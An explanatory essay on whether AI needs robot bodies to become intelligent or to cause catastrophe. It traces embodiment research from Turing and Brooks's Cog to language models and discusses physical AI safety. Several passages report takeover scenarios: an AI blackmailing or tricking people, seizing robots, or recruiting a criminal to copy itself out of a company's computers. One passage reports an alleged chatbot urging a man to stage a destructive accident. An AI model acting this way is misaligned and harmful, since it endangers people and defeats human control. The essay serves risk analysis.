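# Do AI Systems Need Robot Bodies to Be Intelligent or Dangerous?

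## What exactly is being asked about robots and AI catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence and robotics are separate technologies, though people tend to picture them as one and often imagine a robot when they imagine AI going badly wrong. An AI system is software, while a robot is a machine with sensors and motors that acts on its surroundings. Most factory robots have had hardly any intelligence. The AI systems that became famous in the 2020s are language models, which have no bodies. Developers train them to predict text, then train them further to reason, use software and carry out long jobs on a computer.

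The image of robots attacking people is as old as the word "robot". Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched a robot safety laboratory in 2026, recall that the word comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, in which manufactured workers turn on humanity and nearly wipe it out. Newspapers still use the image. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the typical article on AI risk comes with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, counts the robot as one of three mistakes in such articles, along with the ideas that the machine must be conscious and that it must be evil. It says a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

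Many people who worry about AI now give that reply. It answers whether a dangerous AI must have robots, but leaves open whether robots would make a dangerous AI more dangerous. It also leaves open the older question of whether a machine can become intelligent without a body.

### Three claims

The intelligence claim is that a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent. Some AI researchers argued for it from the mid-1980s on, but the success of language models has since made it much harder to defend. A milder version, the "embodiment hypothesis", is still current. Alt and colleagues describe it as the view that a learner with a body picks up some abilities more efficiently, such as an intuitive sense of how objects fall and collide.

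The necessity claim is that an AI needs robots to cause a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" here means many millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control over the future. The definition includes loss of control because it could happen without anyone dying at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loss as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

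Sceptics of AI risk often rely on the necessity claim. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post about how to answer them, reports regular encounters with people who do not fear a misaligned AI as long as it has no body to do harm with. The post's sample argument combines two claims that are easy to confuse: that software has few ways to hurt anybody, and that an AI would not turn on people while it still depended on them for maintenance. Someone who rejects the first but accepts the second would think that robots matter less for carrying out an attack than for maintaining the AI afterwards.

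Then there is the contribution claim: robots are not necessary for a catastrophe, but they add substantially to the risk of one.

Each of these can be true or false regardless of whether the intelligence claim is true. Suppose the intelligence claim is true, and machines can learn to think only if they develop in bodies. A company could train one in a robot, then copy its software to a data centre and connect it to the internet. The copy could still think without a body. If it could do enough damage over a network, the necessity claim would be false even though the intelligence claim is true.

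In the reverse case, a system becomes brilliant from text alone, but people check every request it makes, refuse the harmful ones, and run their power stations and laboratories by hand. Such a system might be unable to cause a catastrophe without machines of its own. Here the intelligence claim is false, but the necessity claim is true.

The contribution claim can be true even of an AI that does not need robots because it can pay people to do its physical work. Hired people ask questions, get frightened, and sometimes go to the police, and robots would raise the risk if they spared the AI those troubles. If willing helpers were always easy to find, robots would add very little and the claim would be false. How the AI became intelligent does not matter in either case.

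The necessity and contribution claims cannot both be true, because the contribution claim concedes that robots are not necessary, but they can both be false. Showing that an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots does not show that robots are harmless.

The intelligence claim is linked to the other two in one way, which may explain why people treat them as one claim. If the intelligence claim had been right, any AI clever enough to be dangerous would have come out of robotics, and capable robots would have existed by the time it arrived. The success of language models made it possible for very capable AI to appear while robots were still clumsy, but it leaves open what happens once robots catch up.

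Alt and colleagues, for example, write that strong evidence against the embodiment hypothesis would make them doubt that robot models need their own safety methods. They would still want ways to watch what robots do and step in quickly.

### What counts as physical AI

Embodiment means having a body with sensors and motors for perceiving and acting on the physical world. Physical AI is AI that acts on the world directly through such machines, including robots. Alt and colleagues also include drones, self-driving vehicles and automated production lines, provided the device controls at least one moving part and has some autonomy, but they exclude AI that acts through people.

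*The case for physical AI safety* (Häon and Stocking, 2026) recounts an allegation, now in litigation, that Google's chatbot Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and instructed him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there that would destroy a truck. He waited, but the truck did not come, and he went home. If the allegation is true, an AI came close to causing physical destruction, but it was not physical AI because it depended on the man to carry out the plan. It would have been physical AI if it had driven a vehicle into the truck itself.

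The vocabulary is loose. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) say in *Embodied AI* that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term that sets recent products apart from traditional robotics. The way robots get their instructions has also changed, and it can differ completely between two machines that look identical.

The oldest way to control a robot is with a fixed program. An engineer specifies the movements, and a robot arm repeats them on every car door that comes down the line. The arm may use a sensor to correct its aim, but it cannot do a job that nobody programmed.

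A person may also steer the robot from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. The operator may wear a headset and hold controllers, or move one robot by hand while a second copies it. The operator supplies all the judgement, which is why a teleoperated robot can look clever on video.

In the newest arrangement, a learned model controls the robot. A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on many robot tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The most common type is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers begin with a model that has already learned from web images and text roughly what a mug is and what "put it in the sink" means. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them teleoperated. Each recording pairs the camera images and the instruction with the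 movements that followed, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar movements itself.

RT-2, the first model of this type, wrote out the robot's movements as if they were words. Newer models often have a separate component for movement. They usually produce a short run of future movements at a time, because a large model computes only a few times a second and the arm must move smoothly in between. The recordings used for training are expensive to make. One well-known model, π0, trained on about 10,000 hours of them.

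The distinction between language models and robot models is already becoming less clear. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, general-purpose models from October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning a task and then writing and running the control code, rather than by outputting movements directly. They count as physical AI under the definition above whenever they do this, and as ordinary software the rest of the time.

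Footage doesn't reliably show which arrangement is in use or how much help the machine is getting. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, adds that it followed a pre-mapped route in its own lane, with a human crew behind it in case something broke.

How a robot is controlled matters for catastrophe because it determines whose aims the robot serves. A robot running a fixed program serves whoever installed the program. A teleoperated robot serves its operator, who could in principle be a hacker or another AI. If a learned model controls the robot, some of the robot's behaviour comes from training, so no engineer wrote that behaviour or can simply read it from the model.

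### Bad aims, bad users and accidents

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant opens a valve and the gas kills people in the next town. There are at least three explanations.

The AI running the robot may have correctly predicted what opening the valve would do, and opened it because the release served a goal it was pursuing. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Or a saboteur may have told it to open the valve, which is misuse. Or it may have misread a label, which would make the deaths an accident. The harm is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better training might prevent the misaligned act, while locks and access controls would do more against the saboteur.

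*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts the risks this way to match dangers to remedies. It calls accidents "mistakes" and gives the example of an AI that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. It uses "knowing" very broadly, so a harmful habit that a model has absorbed in training counts as misalignment even if the model makes no attempt to hide it. The paper also includes structural risks, where many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly and no single one is at fault. A slow slide into dependence on machines could be one of these.

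Perlo and colleagues classify harm differently. They divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental, and they count misaligned behaviour as a cause of accidents, so the same event can have different names in the two papers. The narrower use of "accident", for harm that the system did not foresee, is more useful here because an AI that works against people on purpose will also work around their precautions.

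Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, already works well against mistakes. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives a reason for some caution about robots in particular. It says that a single robot's failure is usually local, but that robots running copies of one model can all fail in the same way at the same moment.

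Real cases can also fall into more than one category. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers. Reducing one danger can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The same point applies to robots, since an army of machines that obeys every order has no misalignment problem, and its danger depends entirely on who gives the orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the advanced AI they have in mind as "generally intelligent (robotic) AI agents", and the brackets leave it unclear how much of the danger is supposed to depend on the robots.

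### Who holds what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they treat robots as optional. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people into helping it. It could also seize existing robots, and the later it arrives, the more of them there will be. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk similarly holds, in the Fundación Innovación Bankinter's *What if AI spirals out of control?*, that robots are not in themselves a threat to human existence, but that every connected robot gives an attacker one more way in. So someone can deny that AI needs robots to cause a catastrophe and still accept that robots add to the risk, in which case the disagreement is about how much they add.

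Alt and colleagues think it is large enough to justify a separate field of physical AI safety. So do Häon and Stocking, whose new Physical AI Safety Institute aims to build one. They concede that today's AI systems could more easily get people to act for them than do the same things with a robot, but they expect this to change soon. In an August 2026 call for papers, Häon invited researchers to a first workshop on the subject, at a robotics conference in Austin in November, and complained that almost nobody works on the safety of robot foundation models. University of Pennsylvania researchers similarly object, in the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, that efforts to align AI with human values have dealt almost entirely with chatbots.

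Some roboticists doubt that these machines will exist any time soon. One is Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the early 1990s, first at MIT and then commercially. Several companies plan to build a humanoid that can step into manual jobs and do them as well as a person for less money. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that to believe this will happen "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking". Someone could accept this forecast about dexterity and timing and still hold the contribution claim about a later period. Brooks does predict that there will be plenty of machines called humanoids within fifteen years, but that they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

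## Why did some researchers think a machine needed a body to become intelligent?

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wrote programs that played chess, proved theorems or did algebra, and these programs needed only a computer with a keyboard and a printer. A few laboratories also built robots, but the belief that a machine needs a body to become intelligent grew into a movement only in the mid-1980s, among researchers who thought that thirty years of AI without bodies had gone wrong.

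### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer, considered both approaches in a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery". One was to replace every part of a man with machinery. Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that the parts would include television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, controlled from a distance by a computer too big to carry. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as slow and impractical. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where Turing expected it to be a serious danger to ordinary citizens, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

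Alan Turing preferred to see what a "brain" could do with hardly any body. He suggested trying it on games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He was less hopeful about language learning, which seemed to him to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible" (quoted in Brooks, 1991, *Intelligence Without Reason*).

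Turing's superior at the National Physical Laboratory disapproved of the report, and it was not published until 1970. The field still went the way Turing had recommended, for much the same practical reasons. In the early 1960s, according to Brooks in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a researcher who wanted a computer to look at something had to photograph it on film, make a print, fix the print to a rotating drum and scan it point by point with a light sensor, while a chess move could be typed in. This difference in effort grew when many people could share one large computer. Brooks estimates that connecting a program to real sensors and motors slowed work on its "intelligent" parts at least tenfold, and probably a hundredfold.

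Many researchers settled on the "blocks world", an imaginary tabletop where a program could stack blocks and reason about them, though they did not think intelligence was about blocks. In 1963 Larry Roberts at MIT had written a program that could find the edges of real wooden blocks in a photograph, and people took this as a sign that they could add vision later. But Roberts had painted his blocks well, controlled the lighting and chosen the background carefully. Almost thirty years later, according to Brooks, no program could extract such clean lines from a single natural image.

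### Robots that planned first

The best-known early robot was Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in California in the late 1960s. Shakey moved between rooms and pushed large blocks to achieve goals that people typed on a teletype. It followed a fixed sequence of steps that researchers later called sense-model-plan-act.

The robot Shakey first took a picture with its camera. A separate computer then picked out the objects and added them to a model of the rooms, written as statements in formal logic. A planning program searched this model for a series of actions that would achieve the goal, and Shakey carried them out, using simpler sensors such as a bump bar to guide each small movement. The planner worked only from the model, so the quality of its plans depended on how well the model described the rooms.

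Building that description took most of the computing time, and these robots were, in Brooks's words, "excruciatingly" slow even with the most powerful computers available. They also depended on simplified surroundings. Shakey's rooms were bare and carefully lit, with dark baseboards that marked where the walls met the floor, and each face of a block had its own colour so that the edges would stand out. Hardly anything moved, though in some experiments a person nicknamed the gremlin secretly shifted a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. A similar robot at Stanford, the Cart, lost track of its position when the sun moved and the shadows shifted. The researchers seem to have assumed that they would get these systems working in a still world first and then extend them to a moving one, but nobody ever did.

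A military project of the early 1980s is better evidence against the scheme than Shakey, because engineers tried both methods on the same job. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted a vehicle that could follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but the models were badly wrong. Under pressure to show a working vehicle, teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University each gave up on the model. Their new programs found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully.

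This counts against detailed world models, at least for following a road. It is weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body, since the vehicle had the same kind of body before and after the change, and Shakey also had a body. The mid-1980s movement wanted machines to have bodies and to be organised differently, and its members often argued for both ideas together.

### Behaviour in layers

Several groups began to rethink the problem around 1984, partly because of the single-chip computer. Brooks and Stein (1993) recall in *Building Brains for Bodies* that it let a few graduate students build the sort of robot that had once taken many engineers.

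Brooks, then early in his career at MIT, became the best-known advocate of the new approach. He called for robots that were both situated and embodied. A situated system responds to what is happening around it now, whereas Shakey's planner worked from a description of the world. An embodied system has a body whose actions immediately change what it senses. A welding arm that repeats a fixed program has a body but is barely situated. By contrast, Pengi, a video-game program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, was situated without having a body. It didn't keep track of individual bees, only of whichever bee was chasing it at the moment.

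Brooks summed up situatedness with the slogan "the world is its own best model." A robot that looks at the room around it often enough has less need for a stored model, because the room itself is always up to date and contains every detail.

Brooks built such robots with the subsumption architecture. An engineer starts with a small network of simple processes that connects sensors to motors and produces one complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. When this works, the engineer leaves it unchanged and adds a second network as a layer on top, then a third. A higher layer can block a signal in a lower one or replace it with its own, but only while it keeps sending. In most of his robots, the lower layer regained control within about a tenth of a second after the higher one stopped sending. The robots had no central model of the world and no central control program.

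The first of these robots, Allen, had three layers, which Brooks (1990) describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. The bottom layer avoided objects by measuring distances with sonar and treating each echo as a push away from its source, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away. The second layer made it wander by choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third made it explore by looking for distant places and heading towards them.

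Suppose Allen is exploring towards the north and a person steps into its path from the north-west. The explore layer's direction has already replaced the wander layer's, but avoidance still affects Allen's path because the program adds the push from the person to the pull towards the goal before it steers. As an invented example, say the pull and the push from a person one metre away both have a strength of 1. When the person is two metres away, the push is a quarter as strong, and Allen turns about 12 degrees to the east of north. At one metre, it turns about 68 degrees. At 70 centimetres, the push is about twice as strong as the pull, and Allen heads slightly south of east, away from its goal.

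If Allen is moving forward and something is directly in front of it, a reflex in the bottom layer stops the robot regardless of what the upper layers are sending. The highest layer sets the destination but cannot switch off avoidance. It also gets no direct signal that the robot has been pushed off course, so it has to calculate this from how far the wheels have turned and then send down a correction.

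A later robot, Herbert, was built to collect empty drink cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell programmed it with no memory longer than three seconds and no messages between its behaviours. The part that looked for cans turned the robot until its arm faced one. The arm's program monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when they stopped. The fingers closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between them, so Herbert would also carry off a can that a person handed to it. The fingers affected the route home too, because Herbert followed a different set of rules at each doorway when they were holding something.

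People who watched Herbert thought it was making maps and planning paths, but it did neither. Brooks reports that it picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours. He mentions only one run in which it did the whole job, and its chips tended to work loose within fifteen minutes. Herbert was good evidence that very little machinery can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but it did not show whether more of the same machinery would produce reasoning.

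Brooks thought a machine would need a body to become intelligent, and he set out his theory in "Intelligence without Representation". Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective with the same title, describes Brooks's paper as a call to remove explicit representations and specially engineered surroundings from robot experiments. Critics took him to mean that a robot should represent nothing. Brooks replied that he objected to complete models and explicitly stored goals, and that a layer of a robot's control system could keep whatever partial representation its task required. Toto, a robot from his laboratory, built a map of the walls and corridors it passed. The map was spread across many small processes that also worked out the robot's route.

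### The case for a body

Brooks's first argument for bodies was that real robots test ideas more honestly than simulations do. The programmer of a simulated robot decides what it sees and whether its actions succeed, and can leave out the difficult parts without noticing. Brooks found that many of the puzzles AI researchers worked on rarely came up with a real robot, while perception and movement, which they had treated as details, became major obstacles.

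Catching mistakes is a good reason to test ideas on robots, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a body. Oren Etzioni made a similar objection in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, arguing that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for someone who wanted to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, he argued, and experiments in them take much less money, effort and expertise. In effect, he accepted that an agent should be situated in a real environment but not that it needed a physical body.

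Brooks also made an argument about meaning, and this one does imply that machines without bodies would fail. Classical AI was based on the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence operates on symbols and that the reasoning part can work without regard to what they stand for. Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output are not enough.

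Some researchers thought a machine needed a body because of the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for, and Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked where a machine could get it. A program may print "the cup is on the table", and the person reading it knows what a cup is, but inside the program "cup" is connected only to other symbols. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads to more words that the learner does not know.

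Harnad proposed building meaning from the bottom up. A system would first learn to recognise some categories through its senses and attach names to them. It could then combine those names to learn new words. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. The need for senses is therefore milder than it first appears, because a modest number of words learned through them could support a large vocabulary learned through language. It is also not obvious that a system needs legs or hands as well as a camera to recognise a horse.

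Brooks drew the stronger conclusion that only contact with the world could end the search for definitions. He applied it to Cyc, a ten-year project whose staff were typing in the common knowledge a reader needs to understand an encyclopedia. They had spent the early years looking for more basic knowledge than they had expected to need. Brooks predicted that they would have to keep looking for still more basic knowledge until the system had some kind of body.

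Brooks also found support in evolution. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates to 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Creatures that could move, sense their surroundings and stay alive took nearly all of that time to evolve, while reasoning and language came very late and very quickly. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along similar lines, and the finding that machines struggle most with what people find easiest is now called Moravec's paradox.

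Brooks acknowledged that the same dates allow the opposite reading. Perhaps evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the previous three billion years. He answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about the robots of 1990, but it has little bearing on a machine that does not need to move around. The time evolution took is also a rough guide to difficulty at best, because evolution did not have reasoning as a goal. And the order in which intelligence arose in animals does not prove that engineers have to follow it.

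The last argument came from linguistics and philosophy. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that abstract thought is built out of bodily experience, and that ordinary language reflects this. People use physical words for things that aren't physical, as when they say that prices rise, that they grasp an idea, or that they lean on a friend for support. Brooks and Stein stated the strongest form of the hypothesis, that all human thought and language is grounded in patterns from the senses and muscles. If so, a machine that had never lifted anything or lost its balance would lack the experience from which people form their concepts.

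Brooks and Stein backed this up with cases from neurology. One patient with brain damage could look at a picture of a dolphin and say where dolphins live, that people can train them and that the US military uses them. But when someone asked him aloud what a dolphin was, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with a wheelbarrow. Brooks and Stein concluded that the brain stores knowledge partly according to the sense through which it arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a single store of knowledge that works the same way however it was acquired.

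This is evidence about people, and a machine might be intelligent without being organised like one. Brooks wrote that the human arrangement was obviously sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary. He agreed with Turing that, in principle, a machine without a full body could pass for a person in typed conversation, but he could not see how anyone would program it.

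### The plan for Cog

By 1990 the movement had robots that could walk over rough ground, follow people and collect cans, but critics kept asking whether the method could go any further. Brooks admitted that he could only hope so. Nobody yet knew how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, or how to build new ones automatically. He contrasted his approach with traditional AI, which had sophisticated reasoning that worked in very simple worlds, and whose researchers hoped to extend it to complicated ones.

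In 1993 he and his MIT colleague Lynn Andrea Stein proposed to move almost directly from insect-like robots to humanoid ones. They planned a five-year project to build a series of humanoid robots, which became known as Cog. The engineering aim was to build a prototype of a general-purpose robot that could use its hands and act by itself, and the scientific aim was to understand human cognition. The robot would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences to accomplish increasingly abstract tasks.

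Brooks and Stein designed robot hardware based on the theory of bodily metaphor. Strain gauges along the spine would let the robot sense its posture and feel the extra load when an arm picked up something heavy. Heat sensors on the motors would show how hard the body had been working, so that the robot could experience something like relief when it relaxed. The arms had to be gentle enough for people to hand things to the robot and for the robot to explore its own body by touching its head.

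They expected symbols to emerge from this in stages. The robot would first respond in the same way to similar sights and sounds, which an observer could already describe as sorting things into categories. Later it would produce the same internal responses with nothing in front of it, which would be a kind of imagination. Language would then let it observe itself. A chart of the planned work, covering September 1993 to September 1997, started with eye movements and reaching, then moved on to recognising faces and taking turns in conversation. The later stages, which Cog never reached, included a primitive language, mental rehearsal, imagination and the "emergence" of multiple drafts, a reference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness.

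The first version was much simpler. It was a torso fixed in place, about 18 inches from the base of the spine to the neck, with no arms, no hearing and black-and-white vision. Brooks and Stein acknowledged that they could only begin to address a few of the problems, and wrote that the main benefits would come from the attempt.

They had also softened the theory somewhat, allowing that some versions of the robot might use symbols in their higher levels. But they did not plan to build its mind out of artificial neural networks, the loosely brain-like programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. They thought most neural network research dealt with isolated parts of the problem and gave little idea of how to organise a whole system. They considered attempts to connect computing with neuroscience more serious, but judged the remaining gap "too large to consider neural-based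 approaches" for a project of this scope.

Brooks had already given more specific reasons in *Intelligence Without Reason*. Back propagation, the standard method of training these networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It was slow, needed tuning by hand, and could get stuck on a poor solution. The networks also had no simple way to handle sights and movements that change from moment to moment, so connecting them to the world took a lot of extra machinery. These were reasonable complaints about the networks of 1991, but in 2018 Brooks wrote in a reply on his blog, "We all had decided that back propagation was a dead end. We were wrong." Developers also use back propagation to train today's language models.

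## Why was the body given up as the key to progress, and what survives of the idea?

Work on Cog stopped in 2003, ten years after it began, and the robot is now in the MIT Museum. Daniel Dennett, who had joined the team, listed speech and handling objects by sight among Cog's planned abilities in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. Cog learned to reach for what it saw but never learned to talk. Over the next twenty years, programs without bodies learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and finally hold conversations, all from recordings and text that people had already stored on computers.

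### How far Cog got

When Cog was four years old, it could move its hand to an object it saw and nod or shake its head to imitate a researcher, according to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*. The team had also taught it to flick its eyes so that an object landed in the centre of its view. After they gave it a new head with completely different mechanics, Cog relearned the movement using the same learning program. According to an article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted, it also learned to recognise faces, throw and catch a ball, and play with a Slinky.

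Brooks and Stein had counted on each skill making harder ones easier to learn, until the robot acquired language and imagination, but there was little sign of this. Brian Scassellati, a graduate student on the project, told MIT News it was "not clear what other tasks will be made easier for Cog" now that it could reach. He was still hopeful, because Brooks's insect robots had learned to walk in a similar way. But if reaching did not help Cog learn anything else, the team would have to build each new skill separately.

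Joanna Bryson, who worked on Cog for its first year and a half, wrote in *The attentional spotlight* (2006) that the project never came close to testing Dennett's theory of consciousness in the way the team had hoped. Brooks had first planned to work up from insects to an iguana and then a cat, and to try a human only if the cat went well. In 1992 he decided that he had one major fight left in him and went straight to the human. Ten years later he explained, as quoted on the blog Artificial Human Companions, that at the slower pace he might have been remembered for the best artificial cat, which "did not quite fit my self-image".

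To make the job easier, Brooks modeled his robot Cog on a two-year-old. Bryson came to suspect that a skilled adult would have suited Brooks's methods better. Each module in the subsumption architecture could store only its current state, from a list an engineer had written beforehand. A two-year-old is still learning what the categories are, so it has to store a lot of experience it cannot yet sort while its brain looks for statistical regularities. Brooks's robots could not store such experience. Bryson's description of a two-year-old fits the training of a language model better than it fits Cog.

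By 2005 Brooks had more modest goals. According to Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, they were a six-year-old's manual dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognise objects.

Cog's failure is poor evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a body, because a body could be necessary without being enough. Cog also had very little memory and ran on 1990s computers. A robot with better learning methods might have gone further.

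### Why layers did not add up to thought

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh saw a problem with the method before Cog existed. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh agreed that people can do a surprising amount without them. For example, someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can choose each move by looking at the shape of the gap and the pieces on the table, and hardly needs to reason.

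A can-collecting robot can work on the same principle, with a streak of red triggering its hand and doing nothing else. By contrast, a creature with the concept of red can notice that an apple and a pot of paint are both red, and can wonder whether an object it has not yet seen is red too. It can combine "red" with any other concept it has. Kirsh argued that concepts are so useful because they can be recombined in this way, and that some kinds of perception, learning and control either depend on this ability or become much simpler with it.

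Adding more layers to a robot gives it more triggers, but no way to think about a can in another building or one that somebody might invent. Artificial Human Companions quotes a programmer at Rethink Robotics, a later company of Brooks's, on what happened to the subsumption architecture: "It doesn't scale." Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is good advice for avoiding a chair, but it doesn't help a robot reason about a prime number or next Tuesday. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Jordanous quotes, called such tasks "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are distant, abstract or non-existent.

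Kirsh's objection challenges the movement's idea that machines should do without central models, not its emphasis on the body. The two issues are separate, because a robot could have concepts and a program on a server could lack them.

### Vacuum cleaners and eye contact

The programme did well commercially. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks credits the behaviour-based approach with more than 20 million robots in people's homes, far more than any other kind of robot at the time. Most were vacuum cleaners from iRobot, a company he co-founded. Behaviour trees, which descend from the method, also control characters in about two thirds of video games. Brooks wrote that people often complained that they had been promised super-intelligent robots and got vacuum cleaners, and that he apologised and told them the work was still in progress.

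Maps also came back into use. A moving robot misjudges how far it has gone and how much it has turned, and the errors add up. In 1985 Brooks and Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Toulouse, independently published the same remedy. When a robot recognises a landmark again, it can work backwards through everything it observed in between and correct its estimates. Over the next twenty years other researchers gave the method a sound statistical basis, and self-driving cars and drones now rely on it. It is one of the most useful ideas in mobile robotics, and it builds the sort of model that Brooks soon began to argue against.

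Cog's other legacy is social robotics, the study of robots that people deal with face to face. When Cog heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards it and its head followed. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview on the website Edge, Brooks remarked that people who saw this found the system "eerily human", even though it had very little inside it. He had told MIT News (1994) that he would know the project had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. This is a bad test of intelligence, since a few well-timed eye movements take a robot a long way towards passing it. But the finding that people respond this way to simple robots has held up, and social robotics grew out of it.

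### Learning from what people had already recorded

The big advances came from neural networks, which Brooks and Stein had rejected for Cog. In the 1980s, researchers could only train networks with two or three layers of artificial neurons. Brooks attributes the revival after 2006 to better training methods, faster computers and the enormous amount of data on the web. Networks of a dozen layers became practical. To teach one to label pictures, researchers showed it millions of images that people had labelled, repeating each image thousands of times.

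Brooks recalls that researchers made progress in speech recognition, then image labelling, then language by removing parts that experts had designed. They dropped hand-built models of phonemes, the small units of sound that make up words, from speech systems. They also dropped the routines that image systems used to find edges, shapes and shading, which researchers had been refining since the blocks world.

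Stored data had a practical advantage over a body. A robot gathers experience no faster than it can move, and each robot costs money and breaks. Developers can send a collection of text to thousands of processors at once, as often as they like.

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a short March 2019 post called "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that search and learning, general methods that can use increasing computing power, had repeatedly beaten methods that built in researchers' knowledge of the problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. The lesson was bitter because researchers had put years into the knowledge that turned out not to matter.

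Brooks replied six days later with "A Better Lesson". As he now retells it, he objected that learning systems still depended on people. Image-labelling systems used convolutional networks, whose designers had decided in advance how the learning program would access the picture. Thousands of people were preparing the training data, and the method needed vast amounts of energy and computing. In 2025 he extended the argument to speech. Before any learning starts, a typical system boosts the high frequencies that carry consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and separates each slice into frequency bands. These techniques go back to telephone engineers, who had to find out how much of a voice they could remove before the listener stopped understanding it.

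Brooks is right that somebody has to choose what goes into a learning system and what comes out, a point he uses in an argument about robots and touch. But this doesn't show that intelligence requires a body, because the engineers who chose the slices of sound supplied that knowledge, and the machine did not need a body to acquire it. Sutton's lesson also counts against Brooks's own robots, in which an engineer designed every layer by hand. It doesn't count against bodies as such, since a robot that learned everything from its own experience, with enough computing power, would be consistent with it.

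Language was the hardest test for the idea that meaning has to come from the senses. To predict the word after "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a language model needs, in some form, the information that glass breaks on stone. It learns this without anyone typing in the rule, because many people have written about broken glasses, and it learns a great many other such regularities from trillions of words of text.

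Brooks predicted that Cyc, the project whose staff were typing in common knowledge, would need some kind of body. Bryson reported in 2006 that the company behind Cyc had spent more than twenty years on it and started over several times, and that its customers used the result for data mining. "No one thinks Cycorp have produced an intelligent entity," she wrote. Brooks was right that Cyc would struggle, but language models later acquired much of the same everyday knowledge without a body. They learned it from huge amounts of ordinary writing, and Cyc had no way to do that.

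Brooks proposed a good test in 2018. Four years earlier, a Google program had astonished AI researchers by captioning a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". Brooks pointed out that the program could not answer any other questions about Frisbees, such as what shape they are, how far a person can throw one, whether one can eat them, or whether a three-month-old baby can play. A present-day language model can answer such questions easily, without any physical experience of Frisbees.

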